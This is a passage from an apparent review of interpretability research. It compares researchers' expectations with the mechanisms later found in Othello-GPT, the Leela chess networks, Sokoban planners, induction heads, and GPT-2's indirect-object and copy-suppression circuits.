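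Olah was therefore right to predict a linear code. Wattenberg's opposite view is better documented, because the original paper calls the representation "nonlinear in an essential way". Neither is on record as guessing that the network would use "mine" and "theirs".

A specialist in game engines might have guessed that the network would encode pieces relative to the player about to move. The chess network Leela, discussed below, receives its input as the player's own pieces and the opponent's, with the board turned to face the player about to move. Its designers chose this format so that the network would not have to learn the symmetry between white and black. But the original probes labelled pieces by colour, which is better evidence of what people expected at the time. Researchers therefore foresaw that the network would represent the board and encode it linearly, but not that the encoding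 would be relative to the player, so the case remains partly matched.

### Many local rules

A programmer would probably update the board after each move and then look for legal moves. Othello-GPT can't update the board this way because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, that would take about as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and the network has eight.

The network can find the empty squares easily because a square never becomes empty again once someone has played on it. The attention heads in the first layer only have to pass on which squares have appeared in the move list. After those heads have run, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

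Disc ownership is harder to track because one move can change it far across the board. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs each move flips, a result they call unexpected. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors against that altered board fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

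Neurons that each apply a narrow rule do part of the computation. Singh and colleagues describe one that earlier researchers had found in the second layer. If somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, since a move at A4 may well have captured the discs beside it, but it can be wrong because the rule doesn't take into account who owned those discs. The rule also applies to only one place on the board.

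Singh and colleagues looked for more such neurons by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, which predicts its activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is "mine". Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, one of the layers that compute which moves are legal. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with their trees, but its predictions became much worse when they removed those neurons.

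They also tested whether the rules were as specific as they looked. For each square, they chose two different lines of discs that could make a move there legal, then switched off the neurons whose trees responded to the first line. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where the first line was present, compared with 0.76% where only the second was. The effect was therefore specific to the first line, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so the network must have other ways to detect that it is legal.

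The other half of the layer 5 neurons don't fit short rules this well. Maar's thesis project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, studied flips along whole lines of discs. Singh and colleagues say it identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their trees do not cover.

Nanda and colleagues also expected the network to complete the board before working out the legal moves, but in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough to predict moves. Editing the network's internal board still changes its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board and simpler cues. Its procedure is unresolved because nobody has a full account of how it assigns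 ownership or combines the two.

### Look-ahead in Leela

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews two examples of similar representations in chess networks. In one, Karvonen showed in 2024 that a transformer trained only on lists of chess moves represents the board and uses that representation. This was easy to predict after Othello-GPT, so it counts as a match with a reconstructed expectation.

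The other example is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath and colleagues probed it for concepts that human players use. The probes detected the "bishop pair", the advantage of still having both bishops, most clearly late in training and in the middle to late layers. This also matches a reconstructed expectation about quantities, but only weakly, because the researchers took their list of concepts from human chess, so their probes could not have found a concept that humans lack.

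Knowing that a network represents the position does not explain how it chooses a good move. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally searches through possible continuations. Its policy network can also play without this search, by processing a position once and giving each legal move a probability. Alone, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It might choose moves by recognising the kinds that tend to work, or by looking ahead internally.

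*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested the second possibility. In a post with the same title, Jenner recalls being "pretty convinced" beforehand that such a strong network had to do something like search, but much less sure that the team could find clear signs of it. Jenner later told Filan (2024), in the podcast interview *38.3*, that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader.

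Leela's policy network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The probability of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers therefore guessed that information about future moves would also be stored at the squares those moves involve.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. To focus on positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, they discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and then those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, white moves a knight to g6, black must capture it with a pawn, and white then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the target square of the third move in the sequence.

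The researchers then used activation patching. They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network, and copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves averaged only 0.55.

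One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting all 4,095 of the head's other weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. The researchers took the heads for the type of piece that would make the third move and blocked them from using information on that move's target square. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so Leela could still represent the move but would have more trouble working out its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles they used for this test, the log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5.

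A probe could also predict the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This difference shows that the probe is not working out the square entirely by itself, and the interventions make it likely that Leela uses the information the probe reads.

The effects vary a good deal between puzzles, and Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show none even after the filtering. The opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The results are weaker when the reply lands elsewhere.

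A commenter on Jenner's post objected that Leela may only be recognising patterns that span several moves. It could have learned, for example, that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the edge of the board. Such a network would also need information about the rook's future square. The experiment with the piece-movement heads counts somewhat against this, because a network using a memorised pattern would not need to work out what the rook can do once it arrives. But those heads probably have other functions too. In the discussion of a sceptical follow-up, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, one respondent defended only the claim about Leela's internal structure, without saying how much of its play is pattern recognition.

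The look-ahead result partly matched a stated expectation. Jenner expected something like it, but the importance of the third move's target square surprised the team, and the paper does not describe the algorithm.

### Whether Leela compares different lines

Search requires comparing several possible continuations, whereas look-ahead can follow just one. Jenner told Filan about an informal test on a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the team interfered with one of the moves, but not when they interfered with both. The team did not turn this into a systematic experiment.

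*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) extended the original methods and found evidence that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how far and how much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

More recently, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the whole computation of a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simpler substitutes for its attention and MLP layers, with only a few features active at a time, and checked some of these features against the rules of chess. For example, one feature in the first layer is active on exactly the squares that hold an opponent's knight. By suppressing features and measuring what changed, they found that largely separate pathways support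 different candidate moves.

In one position, white could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to features that overweighted the defensive role of the pawn on g2.

One would expect separate pathways if Leela compares moves, but also if it scores each move independently by its appearance. Lin and colleagues note that the pathways fit the way the final layer scores moves. Researchers have not yet resolved whether Leela searches and, if so, by what procedure.

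### Correct moves that the last layers discard

The look-ahead study kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so it could not show what happens when Leela fails. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the same network by reading off the move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. Play improved unevenly with depth. In a tournament between versions stopped at different layers, the rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to only 1082 after layer 10, and then to 2268 at the output.

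The study also found many puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. After filtering much as Jenner and colleagues had, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half end in checkmate. In 97% of them, the part of Leela that estimates the chance of winning gives a higher estimate after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

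Sandmann and colleagues first repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions. They found similar patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP layer must have displaced it.

The correct move was part of a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. The researchers proposed that the late layers contain a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they steered the network away from safe concepts, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but is not conclusive, because most of the correct moves were aggressive and almost any push towards aggression would favour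 them.

They call it surprising that Leela discards correct solutions, so this case does not match a stated expectation. It also limits what one can infer from the look-ahead result, because a researcher who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it determined Leela's move would have been wrong about thousands of puzzles.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learns the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its actions do. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. This looked like planning, but it was only evidence about the network's behaviour.

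Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside such a network. The network has three layers that each run three times per move, and each layer keeps a grid of activations with the same layout as the board. This suggested that the network would store its plan square by square. They proposed two concepts it might use. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, if at all, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

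Linear probes decoded both concepts far more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw board. Probes given only one square's activations did almost as well as probes also given its neighbours' activations, so the plan for a square is indeed stored at that square. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps at the start, the decoded plans became more accurate with each round of computation.

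They then tried to change the network's plan in 200 levels they built with a short and a long route for the player. They added the probes' directions to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point to the long one. The network took the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. In similar levels with two routes for a box, the success rate was 56 to 81%. Adding random directions of the same size worked about a third of the time or less.

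The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts developing at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, a textbook method, and note that it differs from the planning algorithms common in this field. This case is a partial match because the concepts fit their stated expectation, but the researchers identified the search method only by watching plans form.

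Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had also found a plan in a network of this type, and the plan predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They were surprised that the network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the planning procedure from that network's weights.

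Each of the three layers has 32 channels, or grids of activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many of the 96 channels represent movement in a particular direction. If the "right" channel for boxes is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square. Researchers can therefore read the plan without training a probe.

The network builds a path in steps:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
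2. Other weights copy this activity to the next square along, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker weights allow the path to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the path. The weights that extend paths also carry the negative activity back along a blocked one and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

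To test the labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The groups differ in size, but erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%. When the researchers removed the weights through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also used their account to get the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

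The same main components appeared in four other networks trained from different starting weights. The account is incomplete because the researchers could not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

The weights confirmed the two-way search that Bush and colleagues had inferred from a different network of the same type. That earlier work gave no reason to expect that single channels would hold the plan, or that the weights that extend a path would also erase it. This case is therefore a partial match, judged against a reconstructed expectation.

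Taufeeque and colleagues also found no sign that the network's path channels record length, although one might expect the network to compare the lengths of its candidate paths because each step slightly reduces the reward. The network favors short routes because paths grow a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects box and target first and then suppresses the other. Using this knowledge, the researchers could make the network take the longer of two routes.

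## Induction heads and learning from context

Researchers can work out every legal move in Othello, but they have no rule that gives the correct next word in a text. Text often repeats itself, though, so earlier words can help predict later ones. If "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" twice in a novel, it is a good guess the third time. Language models use such clues, so they tend to predict later words in a passage better than early ones, even though their weights stay fixed while they process the text. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning.

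Induction heads are one mechanism behind learning from context. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found them in a small language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

### How it matches and copies

If a model has read "blue hat red cup blue", an induction head makes "hat" more likely as the next word, because "hat" followed "blue" earlier. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Each position then holds its own token and a record of the one before it.

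| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Same as the current token, "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no |
| **2** | **hat** | **blue** | **yes** |
| 3 | red | hat | no |
| 4 | cup | red | no |
| 5 | blue | cup | no |

The induction head takes its query from the current token and its keys from the recorded predecessors. The query "blue" matches the record at position 2, so the head attends to that position and copies the token there, "hat".

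Let $e(t_j)$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$. Let $W_{\text{prev}}$ be the matrix through which the previous-token head copies a token, and $W_{QK}$ the matrix with which the induction head compares two positions. The induction head's attention score from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ then contains the term

$$e(t_i)^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1}),$$

which is large when the token before position $j$ is the same as the current one. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. A single layer can't do this in a standard transformer, because a head's score there depends only on the two positions it compares and not on the token that came before either of them.

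### How the researchers found it

Elhage and colleagues were looking for simple patterns in the smallest possible models, and they record no prediction that they would find induction heads. They did know about a cruder kind of copying. In a model with one attention layer, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that once a token had appeared, they made the model more likely to predict it again wherever it would usually fit. Those heads did not use information about what had followed the token last time.

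In the two-layer model, the researchers measured how strongly second-layer heads drew on first-layer heads. Only one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, seemed to matter, and only through the keys. The researchers describe this as a mystery. The attention patterns on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel suggested the answer. The second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the next token.

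The paper may not follow the order of events exactly, but other evidence also suggests that the team came across the mechanism while exploring. According to the credits, Chris Olah "discovered induction heads". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) recall in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they "found a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together".

Elhage and colleagues tested their hypothesis on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary word statistics are useless on such a sequence. The weights also fitted the hypothesis. If a head matches and copies tokens, the matrices for both steps should mostly map each token to itself, which tends to give them positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. The researchers had selected these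 heads for strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues.

The researchers later found a bug in their measure of composition. The bug made the measure respond strongly to the kind of composition that induction heads use and filtered out other kinds. The corrected measure showed that two of the induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model was therefore more complicated than it had looked, and the bug may have made the mechanism easier to notice.

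### Testing the simple account

Redwood Research found the same two kinds of head in its own two-layer models. To test them, the team replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to performance remained. Adam Scherlis describes the tests in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues.

Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, preserved about 65%. Extending the rule to match on the last two tokens added 10 percentage points. Looser matching may account for much of the remaining difference, but these tests don't show that it does.

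They also concern only where the heads attend, not the source of the information that guides them. Redwood used causal scrubbing to test that source. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reported that a small model's induction heads use information from several paths, while the simple account has only two, the token embeddings and the previous-token heads. The important paths were still fairly limited, since only a few positions in the sequence mattered and variation in first-layer attention made little difference.

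Nobody stated an expectation, so we have to infer one from what specialists knew in 2021. They knew that language models can use earlier text, and Olsson and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that many transformers have heads that attend to the previous token. A specialist could have guessed that a model would copy from repeated passages, but the method, shifting the keys one position, would have been harder to guess. The mechanism found in small models therefore partly matches the inferred expectation. The causal evidence for the mechanism's outline is strong, but the evidence that the outline is complete is weaker.

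### A sudden jump during training

Olsson and colleagues then asked how much in-context learning these heads explain. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

Early in training, the difference in loss between early and late tokens in a text was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss). It jumped to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. The jump surprised the researchers because one would expect gradual improvement, and more of it in larger models. The final difference was about the same for all models with at least two layers.

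Induction heads formed in the same period. The paper gives six arguments that they cause most in-context learning, and grades each by model size.

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | All sizes |
| Making induction heads easier to form changes when in-context learning appears | Interventional | Mainly small models |
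| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Small models only |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Shows only that the claim is plausible | Large models |
| The weights show how the heads work | Mechanistic | Mainly small models |
| Small and large models behave alike on the same measurements | Analogy | Large models |

The second argument rests on a prediction. If one-layer models lack in-context learning because a single layer can't record predecessors, giving them that ability should fix the problem. The researchers let each head mix a position's key with the key before it,

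$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

The most direct evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning comes from removing heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to depend on the induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers call the evidence that these heads are the main cause only suggestive. They had no such experiments for their full-scale models.

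Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer an explanation for why induction heads form suddenly. They trained a simplified transformer on sequences from random processes and reduced its learning to two main quantities: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous position, and how strongly the second layer matches on what the first has recorded. Neither lowers the loss much without the other, so the loss is almost flat at the start. Weak statistical regularities in the sequences slowly increase both, until attention sharpens and the loss drops steeply. When the researchers removed the regularity that directly strengthens attention to the previous position, that attention grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, as their theory predicted. The theory does not cover all the optimisers and position encodings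 that transformers use.

### The claim about larger models

Large models contain induction heads. Tom Lieberum found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available families of language models, using the definition from Olsson and colleagues. That definition requires only that a head continue repeated random sequences, and models can do this in more than one way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different procedure, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one.

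They also proposed that induction heads in large models match similar items as well as identical ones. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that could repeat random tokens also helped translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier text to be translated next. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented labelling task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) similarly distinguishes copying text token by token from copying it in larger meaningful chunks.

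Finding a few such heads doesn't show that induction heads account for most in-context learning. That is hard to establish partly because "in-context learning" has two common meanings. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve over a long text, but most researchers are more interested in few-shot learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new case.

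Work from 2023 suggested another mechanism for few-shot learning. According to Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, it showed that a few attention heads pass a short internal description of the task, called a function vector, to the position where the model answers. The vector could represent a task such as "give the opposite". The model can then apply that task to a word whose opposite appears nowhere in the prompt, which it could not do by copying alone.

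Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reported that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. This weakens the case for induction heads as the general mechanism of in-context learning, but it doesn't directly refute the original claim, which was about loss on ordinary text. That claim is unresolved for large models because the original evidence was correlational and the later evidence uses a different measure.

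### Induction circuits with extra parts

By 2026, researchers knew what an induction head should look like and could compare new networks with it. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with MLP layers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains. Each chain had ten states, and the chance of each next state depended only on the current one. If there were more than about 94 chains, the network learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and predict from what had followed them, as an induction head does.

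The researchers then removed connections one at a time to trace the circuit. The queries, keys and values of the matching step ran mainly through the first MLP layer, which an induction head does not need, but the essential computation was the same. This case is classed as partly matched because the expectation, reconstructed from earlier work on induction heads, was correct about the procedure but did not include the path through the MLP layer.

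With fewer processes, the network memorised them and used a different circuit. It represented each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, averaged these vectors over the sequence, and used the average to identify the process. The second MLP layer then combined the average with the current state to make a prediction. The pair vectors can't just be sums of separate vectors for each state, because their average would then show only how often each state occurred, not which states followed which.

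When the researchers replaced the average from one process with the average from another, the network's predictions followed the second process. They call this circuit novel. Work on function vectors had made it plausible that a network would summarise its task in a vector, but not that it would build the vector this way. This case is therefore also a partial match, judged against a reconstructed expectation.

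In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) divide the standard induction head into three units, which attend to the previous token, match it and read out the result. They also studied a task that requires two lookups in a row, with the result of the first used as the query for the second. The circuits they recovered contained the directions needed for this, plus a few extra ones that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. Analyzing only whole attention heads would miss these extra directions. The result partly matched expectations, since earlier work on induction heads gave reason to expect the main units but not the extra directions.

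Musat and colleagues also explain why memorisation can delay an induction head. Suppose a share $f_r$ of the training questions involves rare tokens that a model can't memorise, and that a share $f_v$ of the rest has an answer other than the usual one. Once the model has memorised the usual answers, the training signal for the induction head shrinks by a factor of about

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v.$$

For example, 28% of the signal remains with 10% rare tokens and 20% unusual answers. In a model with three layers, any two can form an induction head, and the random starting weights determine which pair does.

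### A lookup with a gate

Gao and Gao studied few-shot learning in three language models with three to four billion parameters. Their prompts contained short sentences from two classes, such as complaints and compliments, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". The model then had to label a new sentence.

About twenty heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match. The procedure resembles an induction head, except that each label's position stores the preceding sentence's class rather than the previous token.

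The researchers tested this by replacing one example sentence in Qwen3-4B's prompt with a sentence from the other class while keeping the original label. This reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 2.87 nats. Copying only what the model had stored at the label positions in nine of its upper layers reduced it by 2.35 nats. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect. They found no step that resembled gradient descent, which some theorists had proposed to explain in-context learning.

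The circuit also has parts that a simple lookup does not need. One group of heads suppresses the most recent label, much as some heads do in a known circuit for copying names. Removing 24 of them almost tripled the model's preference for the correct answer but left it biased towards the last label it had read.

Another part works as a gate. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. This led the researchers to look for a signal that some label had occurred more than once, and they found a direction in the residual stream that carries it. Without the signal, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt, where there is nothing useful to copy. Adding it shifted the attention of three of the strongest readers towards the matching labels, while adding random directions had little effect. Sixteen early heads that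 detect repeated tokens account for about half of the signal, and the source of the rest is unknown.

Gao and Gao then trained six small transformers on a similar task from scratch. All learned to store and look up labels, but unexpectedly, none developed a gate. The researchers realised afterwards that their account could explain this, because looking up a label always gave the right answer in the training data, even when no label was repeated. To test this explanation, they trained five more networks on data in which prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers. The four that learned the task all developed a gate, which supported the explanation. In two of them, steering a prompt with repeated labels towards the "no repeats" signal reduced the preference for the right answer from about 9 nats to about 1.

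Olsson and colleagues had recorded the idea of looser matching in 2022, and the circuit's readers fit it well. The gate and the heads that oppose the latest label were not part of that idea, so the circuit partly matched an expectation recorded in advance.

Gao and Gao also wrote down predictions before they looked for the circuit in four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The main parts appeared at every size, but some predictions about their strength failed. For example, they expected the combined effect of the heads that oppose labels to grow with each larger model, but the effect fell from 3.76 nats at 4 billion parameters to 3.27 at 8 billion. The comparison across sizes counts as a separate case, and it also partly matched the registered predictions.

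## Circuits for chosen tasks in pretrained language models

Elhage and colleagues came across induction heads while looking for simple patterns in small models. Other researchers start by choosing a task that people have an obvious method for, check that a pretrained language model can do it, and then look for the components responsible. The obvious method gives them an expectation of how the model does the task.

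### Finding the indirect object

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the giver. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in over 99% of such sentences. The right name's logit is 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability.

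The researchers chose this task partly because a simple method solves it. One can list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The researchers traced the responsible heads backwards from the prediction with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, then inserted one head's output from that run into the original run along a single path, such as the direct path to the logits. This showed which heads affect the prediction directly. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names.

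In the order in which the model uses them, the main heads are:

| Position | Heads | Attend mainly to | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "went" | Previous-token heads | First "John" | The word before this one was "John" |
| Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads | First "John" | "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Second "John" | Induction heads | "went" | The same |
| "to" | S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Second "John" | Avoid "John" |
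| "to" | Name movers | "Mary" | "Mary" |

The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, the name "John" and the position where it first appeared. The position has the larger effect. Both change the name movers' queries so that they attend mostly to "Mary", and a name mover copies whatever name it attends to. In over 95% of test cases, the name was among the five tokens that a name mover promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

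If GPT-2 selects the name that occurs once, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands over the milk. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

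### Opposing heads and backup heads

Wang and colleagues found two heads that make the right answer less likely, which the obvious method gives no reason to expect. These heads attend to names just as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculated that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.

They also removed all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the gap between the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads started copying the right name. They added the eight strongest of these "backup" heads to the circuit. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had trained the model to work even with parts missing.

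The induction heads were less surprising, but their role in this circuit is unfamiliar. An induction head would normally use the earlier "John went" to predict "went" again. Here, later heads use its output to locate the first "John".

The result partly matches a stated expectation. The circuit carries out all three steps of the obvious method, but the researchers did not foresee the opposing heads, the backup heads or the new use of induction heads. Their stated reason for choosing the task is the evidence that they had the method in mind beforehand.

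### How much the circuit explains

The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, the model kept 87% of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit with no backup or opposing heads did about as well on this test. A team that looked only for the expected steps could therefore have found them, reported a high score and missed everything unexpected.

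The researchers also ran a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model can't do the task without them.

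The 87% is also inflated because the test kept every connection between the chosen heads, including those the explanation doesn't mention. One of the researchers later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which keeps only the specified connections. About half of the logit difference remained, and only 22% remained in a version that allowed only direct connections between heads in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy on other tasks by as much as 85 percentage points.

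Averages can also hide failures of the model itself. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that fit one set of the original templates and names. The model got a noticeable share wrong, especially with the name Lisa.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained the opposing heads by studying one of them on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love", a word already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about the drink, the name movers promote "Mary", which also appears earlier, so the head lowers its score too, but not enough to change the answer.

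The weights support this explanation. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When the model is about to predict a token, the weights that determine where the head attends match most strongly with that same token in the text, and this holds for 95.7% of tokens.

The researchers then stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original with the stripped head ($D_{\text{stripped}}$) and with the head's direct effect removed altogether ($D_{\text{removed}}$). The share explained is

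$$1-\frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

This is better evidence than most circuits have, because it covers ordinary text and not only sentences built for one task.

Copy suppression also explains some of the recovery after the name movers are removed. With nothing promoting "Mary", the two opposing heads stop lowering its score, which accounts for 39% of the recovery. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers stop. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain the recovery.

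The researchers do not know why such heads form. Removing the head's direct effect shifted GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the idea of hedging, but they point out that the shift could be a side effect.

The result partly matches a reconstructed expectation. Olsson and colleagues had already reported heads that suppress repeated text, so a specialist could have guessed that the opposing heads do something similar in general. It was much less obvious that the head would attend to whatever the earlier layers are about to predict.

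### One task, different circuits

In the original example, Mary's name comes before John's, but the answer is the same if the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store". Wang and colleagues mostly averaged over both orders. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) rebuilt the circuit from sparse-autoencoder features. The rebuilt circuit agreed closely with the original heads but differed subtly between the two name orders.

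Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence. They split the information entering each head into small pieces, each from one earlier component and along one direction. They then removed the most important pieces until the head no longer attended to the same token. The pieces they had to remove became the circuit's connections.

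GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clearly separated groups, one for each name order, and sentence wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, another small open model, the circuits grouped mainly by wording.

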